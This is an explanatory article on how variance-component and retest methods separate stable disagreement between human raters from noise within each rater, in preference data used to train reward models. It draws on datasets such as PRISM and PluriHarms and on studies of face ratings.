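# Separating disagreement between raters from noise within raters in human preference data

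## What is being separated, and why does it matter?

Human preference data are records of people's judgments of AI-generated text. Developers ask people to score an answer or pick the better of two, and use many thousands of these judgments to train language models toward the answers people favour. People often disagree, partly because they consistently want different things and partly because the same person would answer somewhat differently on another day. Statistical methods can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each source, but only if the data collection is suitably designed.

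If two people score the same chatbot answer on a scale from 0 to 100, one may give it 80 and the other 40 for several reasons. They may want different things, as when one likes a cautious, balanced reply and the other finds it evasive. They may agree about the answer but use the scale differently, since some people compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a higher baseline (Raj, *PEBS*, 2026). They may read the question differently, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Or one of them may be answering carelessly or without an opinion, like the person in the same paper who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

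A rater is a person who judges AI outputs (sources also say annotator, user or judge). An item is what the rater judges, usually one response to a prompt (the user's message) or a pair of responses to the same prompt. An occasion is one instance of a rater judging an item. Variance measures the spread of a set of numbers as their average squared distance from their mean. For example, the scores 80 and 40 have a mean of 60, and each lies 20 points from it, so their variance is 400.

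Suppose both raters score the answer again a week later. If they give 78 and 43, most of the spread is between-rater variance, which comes from stable differences between raters. If they give 45 and 75, most of it is within-rater noise, the variation in one rater's judgments of the same item across occasions. Random-effects models separate the two for many raters and items at once.

Repeating the question exposes carelessness but does not rule out the other three explanations. A harsh scorer will still be harsh next week, and a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still read it that way. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such a rater can look highly reliable on a retest while answering a different question from the one the developers meant to ask. Between-rater variance therefore includes more than value disagreement, the stable difference that reflects what raters want.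 Isolating value disagreement requires removing the noise and then the effects of scale use and misreading.

Real preference data rarely shows why two raters disagreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives two examples from a public dataset called MultiPref. On whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, one rater preferred a flat "no" and another preferred a reply that called the question open. On a request for five blue cocktails, one rater preferred a bare list of recipes and another preferred the version with a chatty introduction. The paper presents the first as a difference of content and the second as a difference of style. Both interpretations are plausible, but with only one choice from each rater, we can't tell whether either would choose the same way again.

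### How judgments train a reward model

Developers commonly use these judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the process in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then collect judgments of the model's answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

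When the judgments are ratings, training the reward model is a form of regression. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) train one kind of reward model to predict scores on a five-point scale by minimising the squared error. For the two raters above, a prediction of 60 minimises the squared error, although neither of them gave that score.

Pairwise choices need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In words: the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on how much higher A's reward is. In symbols, with x for the prompt and r for the reward,

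$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A reward advantage of 1 raises a response's probability to about 73%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so pairwise data can determine only differences in reward. Training fits the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

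Neither procedure includes a variable for the rater, and Raj describes the standard objective as dropping the annotator index. Suppose that 70 of 100 recorded choices favour A over B. The best-fitting difference in reward is log(70/30), or about 0.85, whether every rater picks A seven times in ten or 70 raters always pick A and the other 30 always pick B. The first population is all noise and the second all stable disagreement, but both produce the same reward model. In practice, developers assume the first case. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats variation in preferences as noise around an agreed ranking.

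If the disagreement is real, the same fit acts as a vote among raters. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out a theorem that, in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a free choice of reward for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) derives the same result for what it calls hidden context, which includes the rater's identity.

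Borda's rule can overrule a majority. If 55 raters rank three responses A, B, C in that order and 45 rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by 55 to 45. B loses to A by the same margin but beats C by 100 to 0, so B wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average against A's 55%, and the reward model ranks B first. Some developers reduce each pair to its majority choice before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts majority contests won and ranks A first. Borda's rule favours responses that few people strongly reject, and its critics object that this rewards blandness. Which rule is better depends on how one thinks two groups with settled, opposed preferences should share a model, a question that developers overlook if they assume all disagreement is noise.

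### What each diagnosis calls for

Averaging repeated judgments reduces noise. If one person's scores typically vary by 20 points between occasions, and the errors are independent, the average of four scores varies by only 10. Improving the quality of each judgment also helps. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends finding and fixing mistakes and clarifying the task, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight responses that don't reflect a preference.

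None of this resolves a disagreement between two raters who want different things. More data would estimate their average more precisely, but the average would still suit neither. Developers can either personalise the model, so that it follows each user's own preferences, or openly choose an aggregation rule and defend it. If raters misread the question, the developer should rewrite it. For example, if half the raters take "helpful" to mean "comforting", a model personalised to them would reflect the question's wording rather than what they want. Differences in how raters use the scale require only a correction to each rater's scores, which Raj's method provides.

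Disagreement on a single item can have several causes, so diagnosing it means estimating how much each one contributes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and notes that these interact: an unclear task can make raters inconsistent, and an ambiguous text can divide them systematically according to who they are.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much the assumption can matter. Three to five raters compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels for each pair and averaged them. They discarded the 10% of tasks on which even those three labels lay more than two points apart, and also excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But removing outlying labels raises agreement whether they were mistakes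 or sincere minority views, so the increase doesn't show whether the filtering removed errors or real preferences.

Some evidence suggests that raters disagree because their preferences differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), as cited by Xu and colleagues, found that over 30% of examples in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. These findings come from reading samples of contested pairs and sorting them by likely cause: prompts with several valid interpretations, tastes in length and format, and differing views of when a chatbot should refuse. This method establishes that a reasonable person could have preferred either response, but not that these raters held a stable preference.

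The opposite error, mistaking noise for values, also causes problems. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. But the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so the filter may have removed a point of view together with the noise. Whether such filtering improves a reward model remains untested.

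### Three datasets

Much of the evidence comes from three public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduces the dataset of the same name, which supplied the harm ratings just mentioned.

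| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, from 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 100, from the US |
| Judgments | 68,371 scored responses | 233,319 comparisons | 15,000 ratings |
| What raters judge | AI responses in their own conversations | Sets of four AI responses | Users' prompts |
| Form of judgment | Slider, recorded as 1–100 | Choice of the best response | Harm score, 0–100 |
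| Shared items | Very few | 2,582 prompts with at least 10 raters each | Every rater judges all 150 prompts |

PRISM participants held live conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to hold two conversations on any subject, two on something important to the participant's values and two on a controversial matter. The participant wrote the opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the numeric score. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two responses a turn. Participants received no guidelines on what counts as a good answer.

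PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same items. A participant with a high average score may be generous, or may have asked questions that chatbots answer well. Some prompts coincide, and Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of people asking "Does God exist?", seven of them religious and seven not, but each conversation was live and had its own responses. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the slider adds noise within a person and makes scores harder to compare between people. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice from the opening set. They take this as a sign that one model will not satisfy everyone, but careless scoring would also lower that figure. Later interpretations of PRISM differ. Ghafouri and colleagues use it to argue that many ratings have no stable preference behind them. Raj finds that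 some raters' scores rise more steeply with a reward model's scores than others' do, and attributes this mainly to values.

Community Alignment has the overlap between raters that PRISM lacks. Some opening prompts were set in advance, so many people chose among the same four responses, but raters wrote all later prompts themselves. The median rater completed 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues also changed how the candidate responses were generated. On a set of everyday prompts, four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Raters cannot reveal a preference for a kind of response they are not offered. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and the dataset uses this technique. The amount of disagreement in Community Alignment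 therefore depends partly on how different Zhang and colleagues made the responses.

PluriHarms has the most regular design, with all 100 raters scoring all 150 prompts. Instead of judging AI responses, raters read a user's prompt, imagined that an AI system gave a helpful and accurate reply, and scored the potential harm according to their own values. Li and colleagues preferred prompts because they do not depend on any particular model and allow more ratings per person. They generated 62,612 candidates and selected 150, deliberately including a surplus of borderline cases, so disagreement should be higher than it would be on ordinary requests. Because every rater scored every prompt, an analyst can distinguish a lenient rater from a harmless prompt, which is difficult with PRISM. But each rater scored each prompt only once, for a total of 15,000 ratings. If a generally lenient rater gives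 one prompt a score of 95, there is no second score to show whether the rater meant it or moved the slider by mistake.

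## How does a random-effects model divide up ratings?

A random-effects model writes every score as a sum of parts and estimates how much each part varies. The standard version for ratings assumes a crossed design, in which every rater scores every item, ideally more than once. If $y_{rit}$ is the score that rater r gives item i on occasion t, then

$$y_{rit} = \mu + a_i + b_r + c_{ri} + e_{rit}.$$

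Here μ is the grand mean, the average of all scores. The item effect $a_i$ is how far the item's average across raters is above or below μ. The rater effect $b_r$ is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. The rater-by-item interaction $c_{ri}$ is a rater's stable liking for a particular item, beyond what the item and rater effects predict. The residual $e_{rit}$ is whatever changes when the same rater judges the same item again.

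Suppose the grand mean is 60 and people on average score a particular response 10 points above that mean. A rater who usually scores 15 points below everyone else should give the response 55. If that rater would average 75 for it over many occasions, the interaction is +20. If today's score is 68, the residual is −7.

The effects are called random because the raters and items are treated as samples from larger pools. The analyst is more interested in how much leniency varies across the pool of raters than in how lenient any one rater is. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, contrasts this with a fixed effect, where the conclusions apply only to the raters or scales in the study. Each random effect has a mean of zero and its own variance, called a variance component. If the effects are independent, the components add up to the total variance of the scores.

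### A worked example

Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 might have a total variance of 1,000, with 200 for items, 100 for raters, 150 for the interaction and 550 for the residual. An analyst can't observe these components directly but can check the correlations they imply.

Two scores that one rater gives the same item share the item effect, the rater effect and the interaction, and differ only in the residual. Their correlation is (200 + 100 + 150)/1,000, or 0.45. Two scores that different raters give the same item share only the item effect, so their correlation is 200/1,000, or 0.20. Both are intraclass correlations, the fraction of the total variance that two scores share because they belong to the same group. Many papers instead report the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores across items. A rater's leniency doesn't affect this correlation because it is constant across items,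 so the result is 350/900, or 0.39, for one rater at two times and 200/900, or 0.22, for two raters.

Two raters can score the same item differently because of leniency, interaction and residual noise, which together have a variance of 800. Residual noise contributes 550 of this, or 69%, the interaction 19% and leniency 12%. The gap between the two raters' scores has a standard deviation of 40 points, compared with 33 for the gap between one rater's two scores for the same item.

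If each rater scores each item only once, as in PluriHarms, there is only one score from which to estimate both the interaction and the residual for each rater-item pair, so the 150 and the 550 merge into a single component of 700. All 700 could come from stable taste, in which case raters would repeat themselves perfectly, or from noise, in which case the same-rater correlation would be only 0.30. The data would look the same in both cases, and collecting more raters or items would not distinguish them. In PRISM, where hardly any two people score the same response, the item effect also merges with the other two, leaving 100 for raters and 900 for everything else.

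### Estimating the components

The older estimation method uses mean squares, which are variances of averages, scaled up by the number of scores behind each average. Suppose 100 raters each score 50 items twice. Each rater's average then comes from 100 scores, so most of the noise cancels out. Those averages have a variance of 100 + 150/50 + 550/100, or 108.5, and multiplying by 100 gives a mean square of 10,850. The same reasoning gives an expected value for every mean square:

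| Source | Expected mean square | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | residual + 2 × interaction + 200 × item | 40,850 |
| Rater | residual + 2 × interaction + 100 × rater | 10,850 |
| Rater-by-item interaction | residual + 2 × interaction | 850 |
| Residual | residual | 550 |

The analyst calculates the four mean squares from the data, sets them equal to these expressions and solves for the variance components, starting with the residual. The residual component is 550, the interaction component is (850 − 550)/2 = 150, the rater component is (10,850 − 850)/100 = 100 and the item component is (40,850 − 850)/200 = 200.

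Mean squares from real data differ from their expected values by chance, and Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call the resulting instability of the estimates the Achilles heel of the approach. In this example, the true interaction variance is 150, and their formula gives its estimate a standard error of about 10. With 10 raters and 10 items, the standard error would be about 77. Chance can also make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a variance. If the interaction mean square were 520 and the residual mean square 550, the estimate would be −15.

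Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but they differ on when to do so. Shavelson and Webb describe an early proposal to use the zero in the remaining calculations, and note that the modified estimates are biased. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which applies the method to language models as raters, keeps negative estimates while solving for the other components and sets the negative estimates to zero only for reporting.

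Most current software uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the components that make the recorded scores most probable, usually assuming that every effect follows a normal distribution. It tends to underestimate variances because it treats the fitted grand mean as the true one. REML corrects for this by using only the variation left after fitting the mean, much as the usual sample variance formula divides by n − 1 instead of n. When the grid of scores is complete and no estimate is negative, REML and mean squares give the same answer.

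REML works even when some raters have not scored some items. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) used it on 239,521 expert ratings of 193,128 biomedical papers, an average of about 1.2 ratings per paper. But when each rater scores each item only once, REML cannot separate the rater-by-item interaction from noise, so it returns the same merged component as the mean squares do.

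### From measurement error to private taste

The model comes from psychological and educational testing. In *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, Brennan (2003) dates the essentials of generalizability theory to technical reports that Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam wrote in 1960 and 1961. He traces its roots to work on the analysis of variance by Ronald Fisher and others. Generalizability theory splits the single error term of classical test theory into a component for each source of error, so a tester can see which source to reduce.

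Shavelson and Webb illustrate this with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from the survivor-by-interviewer interaction was 1.82. The scores therefore depended almost as much on how a survivor came across to a particular interviewer as on how anxious the survivor was. The theory's summary figure, the generalizability coefficient, is an intraclass correlation that divides the variance of interest by the sum of that variance and the remaining error. It was 0.33 for one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 for two of each.

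In this tradition the interaction counts as error, as it also does when a developer wants only the average opinion of a response. In the worked example, the coefficient for ranking items with n raters is 200/(200 + 700/n), which is 0.22 for one rater and 0.97 for a hundred. The average becomes very reliable even though the raters disagree as much as before.

In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) argued that research on facial attractiveness had overlooked this point. Many psychologists had taken the high reliability of average ratings as proof that people largely share a standard of beauty. Hönekopp pointed out that the average rating from 80 judges would have a reliability of 0.90 even if their individual ratings correlated at only 0.10. He proposed treating the item component as shared taste and the rater-by-item interaction, which testers had treated as error, as private taste. To separate private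 taste from noise, he had people rate every face twice, a week apart.

Hönekopp calculates the individual share, which he calls the beholder index, by dividing private taste by the sum of private and shared taste. This leaves out both the residual and leniency. In the worked example, the index is 150/(150 + 200), or 0.43. Private taste (the interaction) therefore makes up 43% of the stable variation excluding leniency, but only 15% of the total variation in scores.

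### Does leniency count as taste?

Researchers disagree about whether to set the rater component aside. Hönekopp imagines three faces with average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and a judge, Jessica, who repeatedly rates them 1, 2 and 3. She may use the scale more strictly than other people, in which case she agrees with them completely. Or she may like all three faces less, and might turn down a date that another judge would accept. If her low average counts as taste, the rater component is added to the interaction, and the individual share in the worked example rises from 150/350 to 250/450, or 0.56, with the same data.

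A similar shift appears in real data. In Hönekopp's first experiment, with 77 faces, the share was 0.49 without the rater effect and 0.57 with it. In a third experiment, with 100 judges, the figures were 0.44 and 0.57. Hönekopp also recorded how long those judges looked at the faces. People generally looked longer at attractive faces, and judges who gave higher ratings overall tended to look longer too, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. He concluded that leniency partly reflects real liking. With correlations of that size, differences in how judges use the scale could also explain much of the leniency.

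A practical reason to treat the rater effect in preference data as mostly leniency is that it doesn't change how a person ranks the responses. If a model learned that someone scores every response 10 points lower than everyone else, it would predict that person's scores better, but the offset is no reason to give them different answers. In a choice between two responses, the offset cancels out. The interaction is the better candidate for value disagreement because it can reverse the order, so that one rater's favourite is another's second choice.

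A stable interaction between a rater and a response may not reflect real disagreement. If most people rate one response 20 points above the mean and another 20 points below it, a rater who doubles both distances has interactions of +20 and −20 but agrees with everyone else about which response is better. A rater who consistently misreads the question also produces a stable interaction.

The individual share depends on the items as well as the people. Hönekopp split his faces into a group with middling average ratings and a group with very high or very low ones. Averaged over three experiments, the individual share without the rater effect was 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the extreme ones. The interaction variance, which reflects private taste, was similar in both groups (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance between faces, which reflects shared taste, was 0.13 for the middling faces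 and 1.26 for the extreme ones. A dataset of borderline prompts, like PluriHarms, should therefore produce a higher individual share than one that mixes harmless requests with appalling ones, even with the same raters.

The split between shared and individual variance also depends on the question and the response scale. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) reports that shared variance was larger than individual variance when people judged how masculine a face looked, but smaller when they judged trustworthiness. Yes-or-no answers also gave more shared variance than multi-point scales. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is helpful seems closer to judging trustworthiness, so the individual share might be fairly large, but results from one rating task are a poor guide to another.

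### Testing the method on faces, objects and patterns

Martinez, Funk and Todorov (2020) tested whether variance component analysis gives sensible answers when the right answer is roughly known. They had 124 people rate the beauty of 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects or 50 grids of random colours. Each person saw one kind of image and rated every image twice. Ratings of faces were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.62 between the same rater's first and second ratings. Different raters partly agreed about faces, with a correlation of 0.34. For objects, the same-rater correlation was 0.49, but the correlation between raters was almost exactly zero. For colour grids, both were close to zero, at 0.07 and 0.00.

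The estimates for faces included a sizeable item component and a sizeable interaction. Objects had an interaction but almost no item component, as expected if people have steady tastes that they don't share. Grids had neither, but they had a large rater component because some people gave higher ratings than others throughout, even though they could barely reproduce their own ratings of particular grids. Including the rater component in the individual share would make this look like strong personal taste. This is a good reason to report the rater component separately and to check repeatability before interpreting it.

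Martinez and colleagues compared the method with an index that combines squared correlations between raters with squared correlations within raters. Squaring makes a negative correlation count as agreement, since −0.3 becomes 0.09. They corrected the formula for this, but in simulations the index still gave implausible results when reliability and agreement were low. The variance components performed better, with the item component growing as the simulated raters agreed more and the interaction component growing as each rater became more self-consistent.

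A further comparison used people who had rated the same images ten times. As the researchers averaged more repeats, the correlation between raters of faces rose from 0.38 to 0.49, so any index based on it depends on how many repeats a study includes. Averaging the repeats before fitting the model also shrinks the residual, which makes every other component look like a larger share of the total. When the analysis kept the repeats as separate scores, the average variance components stayed about the same. Estimates from only two repeats were still imprecise, and the individual share for faces ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 depending on which two of the ten the researchers used.

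This division assumes that a second rating is independent of the first. If people remember their earlier answer and repeat it, the residual is too small and the estimate of stable taste includes some noise. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, found that memory had a large effect when people repeatedly rated a single image, but changed the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10% in sets of nine or more images. The effect could differ for chatbot answers, which might be easier or harder to remember than images.

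The basic model also simplifies by using the same residual variance for every item. Frank and Harrison (2026), in *Modeling individual differences in chord pleasantness judgments*, had 106 people rate 68 musical chords and found that the chords differed both in how much people's stable preferences varied and in how noisy the responses were. If prompts differ in the same way, a single set of variance components describes the average prompt and may be wrong for a contested one.

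### Two meanings of "noise"

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses different names for the same components. The book is about professional judgments that ought to agree, such as the sentences that different judges would give the same defendant. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe three sources of variation. Level noise is the difference between generally severe and generally lenient judges, which is the rater effect. Occasion noise is the day-to-day variation in one judge's decisions, which is the residual. Pattern noise arises because judges respond differently to particular cases, as when a severe judge is lenient with one kind of offender.

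Definitions of pattern noise vary a little. Sibony and Sunstein list it separately from occasion noise, while *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the whole judge-by-case interaction, with a stable part and an occasion part. On that broader definition, the worked example has level noise of 10 points (the square root of 100) and pattern noise of about 26 (the square root of 700). *Precision in the Face of Noise* explains that the squares add up to the square of the total, which the book calls system noise. Here the total is about 28 points. One score per rater and item is enough to estimate all three figures, because they don't require splitting the 700 into its stable and occasion parts.

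Within-rater noise corresponds only to occasion noise. Stable pattern noise is the rater-by-item interaction, which a developer would want to learn in order to personalise a model. Sibony and Sunstein write that pattern noise reflects people's "values, preferences, and tastes". They still call it noise because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on the tastes of whichever judge is available, but that objection has much less force when a person is choosing a chatbot answer for their own use.

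Ward and colleagues follow the book's usage in their study of biomedical papers. Differences in severity between experts accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers for only 18%. The remaining 56% was a mixture of stable pattern noise and occasion noise. To recover some of the stable pattern noise, they allowed the weights on six features of a paper to vary between experts. They derived these features from tags the experts had attached, such as "New Finding". The individual weights appeared to account for 49.5% of the variance, and severity for another 11.5%.

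Ward and colleagues then shuffled the features at random among the ratings, and the 49.5% fell to 0.6%. This check is useful because it shows what the method returns when the effect is absent. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which applies variance components to language models' preferences, argues that a variance share means nothing without that comparison. The drop makes it unlikely that the experts' individual weights are purely an artefact of a flexible model, but their size is doubtful. The full model's conditional R², the share of variance explained by all its effects together, was only 0.42, which is hard to reconcile with experts alone accounting for 61%.

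## How much do raters contradict themselves?

Most preference datasets record one answer from each rater per item. For choices between two responses, a short calculation shows that disagreement between raters can't be separated from noise within raters using such data, but can be if each rater answers the same item twice.

### What a second answer adds

Take one pair of responses, A and B, and let $p_h$ be the probability that rater h chooses A on any given occasion. A rater with a firm preference has a $p_h$ of 0 or 1, and a rater with no preference has a $p_h$ of 0.5. Let p be the average of $p_h$ across raters, which is also the expected share of choices that favour A. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the choices have a variance of p(1 − p), which splits into within-rater noise and between-rater variance:

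$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_h(1-p_h)\big]}_{\text{within-rater noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_h)}_{\text{between-rater variance}}.$$

The noise term is $p$ minus the mean of $p_h^2$, and the between-rater term is the mean of $p_h^2$ minus $p^2$. They sum to $p - p^2$ because the mean of $p_h^2$ cancels.

Single choices reveal only the left-hand side of the equation. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that if m randomly drawn raters each choose once, the share choosing A has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. This formula contains p but not the individual $p_h$, so even a million single choices would let us estimate p precisely without showing how much of the variation is disagreement between raters and how much is noise within them.

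Now suppose each rater judges the pair twice. Rater h gives the same answer both times with probability $p_h^2 + (1-p_h)^2$, or $1 - 2p_h(1-p_h)$. The average of this over raters is the expected retest agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. Two different raters agree with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{retest agreement} - \text{between-rater agreement} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_h).$$

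An analyst can estimate the between-rater variance by halving the gap between the percentage of the time two raters disagree and the percentage of the time one rater contradicts themselves when judging the same pair again. With many pairs of responses, the analyst calculates both percentages on the same pairs, and the result is the average variance across those pairs.

Three very different populations can all split 50/50 between A and B:

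| Population | Within-rater noise | Between-rater variance | Retest agreement | Between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps of equal size | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| Coin-tossers with no preference | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal camps that follow their favourite 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.09 | 68% | 50% |

Only the repeated ratings distinguish them. Everyone in the 80% camps has a definite favourite, yet stable disagreement makes up just 36% of the variance (0.09 out of 0.25), so a fairly modest error rate can hide much of a real division.

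Retest agreement alone does not show whether raters have different preferences. If all raters shared one favourite and chose it 80% of the time, retest agreement would again be 68%. But different raters would also agree with each other 68% of the time, so the between-rater variance would be zero.

The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answers and don't change their minds. Memory makes raters look too consistent. Coin-tossers who remembered and repeated 36% of their first answers would have a retest agreement of 68%, the same as the 80% camps. Real changes of mind make raters look too noisy. Firm camps would also have a retest agreement of 68% if 32% of raters switched sides between sessions. A longer gap between sessions makes raters less likely to remember their answers but more likely to change their minds. A rater who tends to pick the response on the left will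 also look consistent unless the researchers vary the order.

### A retest after three days

Direct retests of people's preferences between chatbot answers are scarce, and the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is small. The study had 87 people compare pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal details about them. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

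They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Changing to "about the same" counted as disagreement, so they may have reversed their preference in fewer than 24 comparisons.

The sample is too small for precise estimates. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 68.0% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with a standard error of about 11. A gap in this direction is expected, since people should waver more when they see little difference, but chance could explain it.

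The researchers had also used a language model to pick 15 of each participant's 100 candidate queries, selecting pairs of answers that differed substantially. People might agree with themselves less often when the answers are more similar. Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 comparisons with a strong preference. This makes the test cleaner but excludes close calls.

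The 68.0% happens to match the 80% camps in the table, but it doesn't show that such camps exist. Participants judged answers to their own queries, so no two people saw the same pair, and there is no between-rater agreement to subtract. The result is evidence of substantial within-rater noise, but we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement between people is stable.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement both within and between raters, although for a descriptive judgment and not a preference. Eight people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately in meaning and in form. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Of the 24 repeats for each question, the score was identical in 16 for overall similarity, 18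 for form and 19 for meaning, and it never moved by more than one point. Different raters were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons, so some of their disagreement appears to be stable. These results are not directly comparable with the 68.0%, but they suggest that people can be quite consistent about some properties of chatbot text.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated prompts in datasets that were not designed to include them. They used an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. This let them find nearly identical prompts that the same person had encountered. In PRISM, they required a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They used a threshold of 0.7 in PluriHarms because its raters never saw the same prompt twice. They called two ratings inconsistent if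 the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean gap between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The paper concludes that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater, but the PRISM figures do not fit together. A pooled inconsistency rate of 20% can coexist with a per-rater median of 56% if a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs. The mean gap of 23.7 points is harder to explain. About 80% of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, so they can contribute at most 12 points to the mean. The 136 inconsistent pairs would then need an average gap of at least 59 points to make up the rest. Yet 44 of those pairs averaged only 35, so the other 92 would have to average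 about 70.

A robustness check in the same paper may explain this. It includes 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The 56.4% median and the 23.7-point gap would make sense if they came from this larger pool and only the 19.9% figure came from the smaller one.

The larger pool may not measure inconsistency. The similarity threshold applies to prompts, and PRISM participants scored up to four different responses to each opening prompt. Four responses make six pairs, so 1,500 people with six conversations each could supply up to 54,000 pairs of ratings for different responses to the same prompt. A 15-point gap within such a pair is often just a preference for one response. The smaller pool has the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had identical responses. The 56% figure is therefore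 poor evidence that people contradict themselves.

### The 44 identical cases

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. The researchers read each case and sorted it into one of four categories:

| Category | Cases | Mean gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
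| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to express | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the task or response | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
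| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a remark about leaders of insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The categories come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to political questions changed almost at random between interviews, and proposed that these people had no attitude to report. Psychologists, including Paul Slovic, later argued that people often build a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations are prominent at that moment.

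Someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions ($p_h = 0.75$) may have a weak but real preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. A $p_h$ of 0.5 is more ambiguous, since it could describe a person who doesn't care or one torn between two good considerations. Retest agreement is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The four categories are an attempt to do so by looking at the content.

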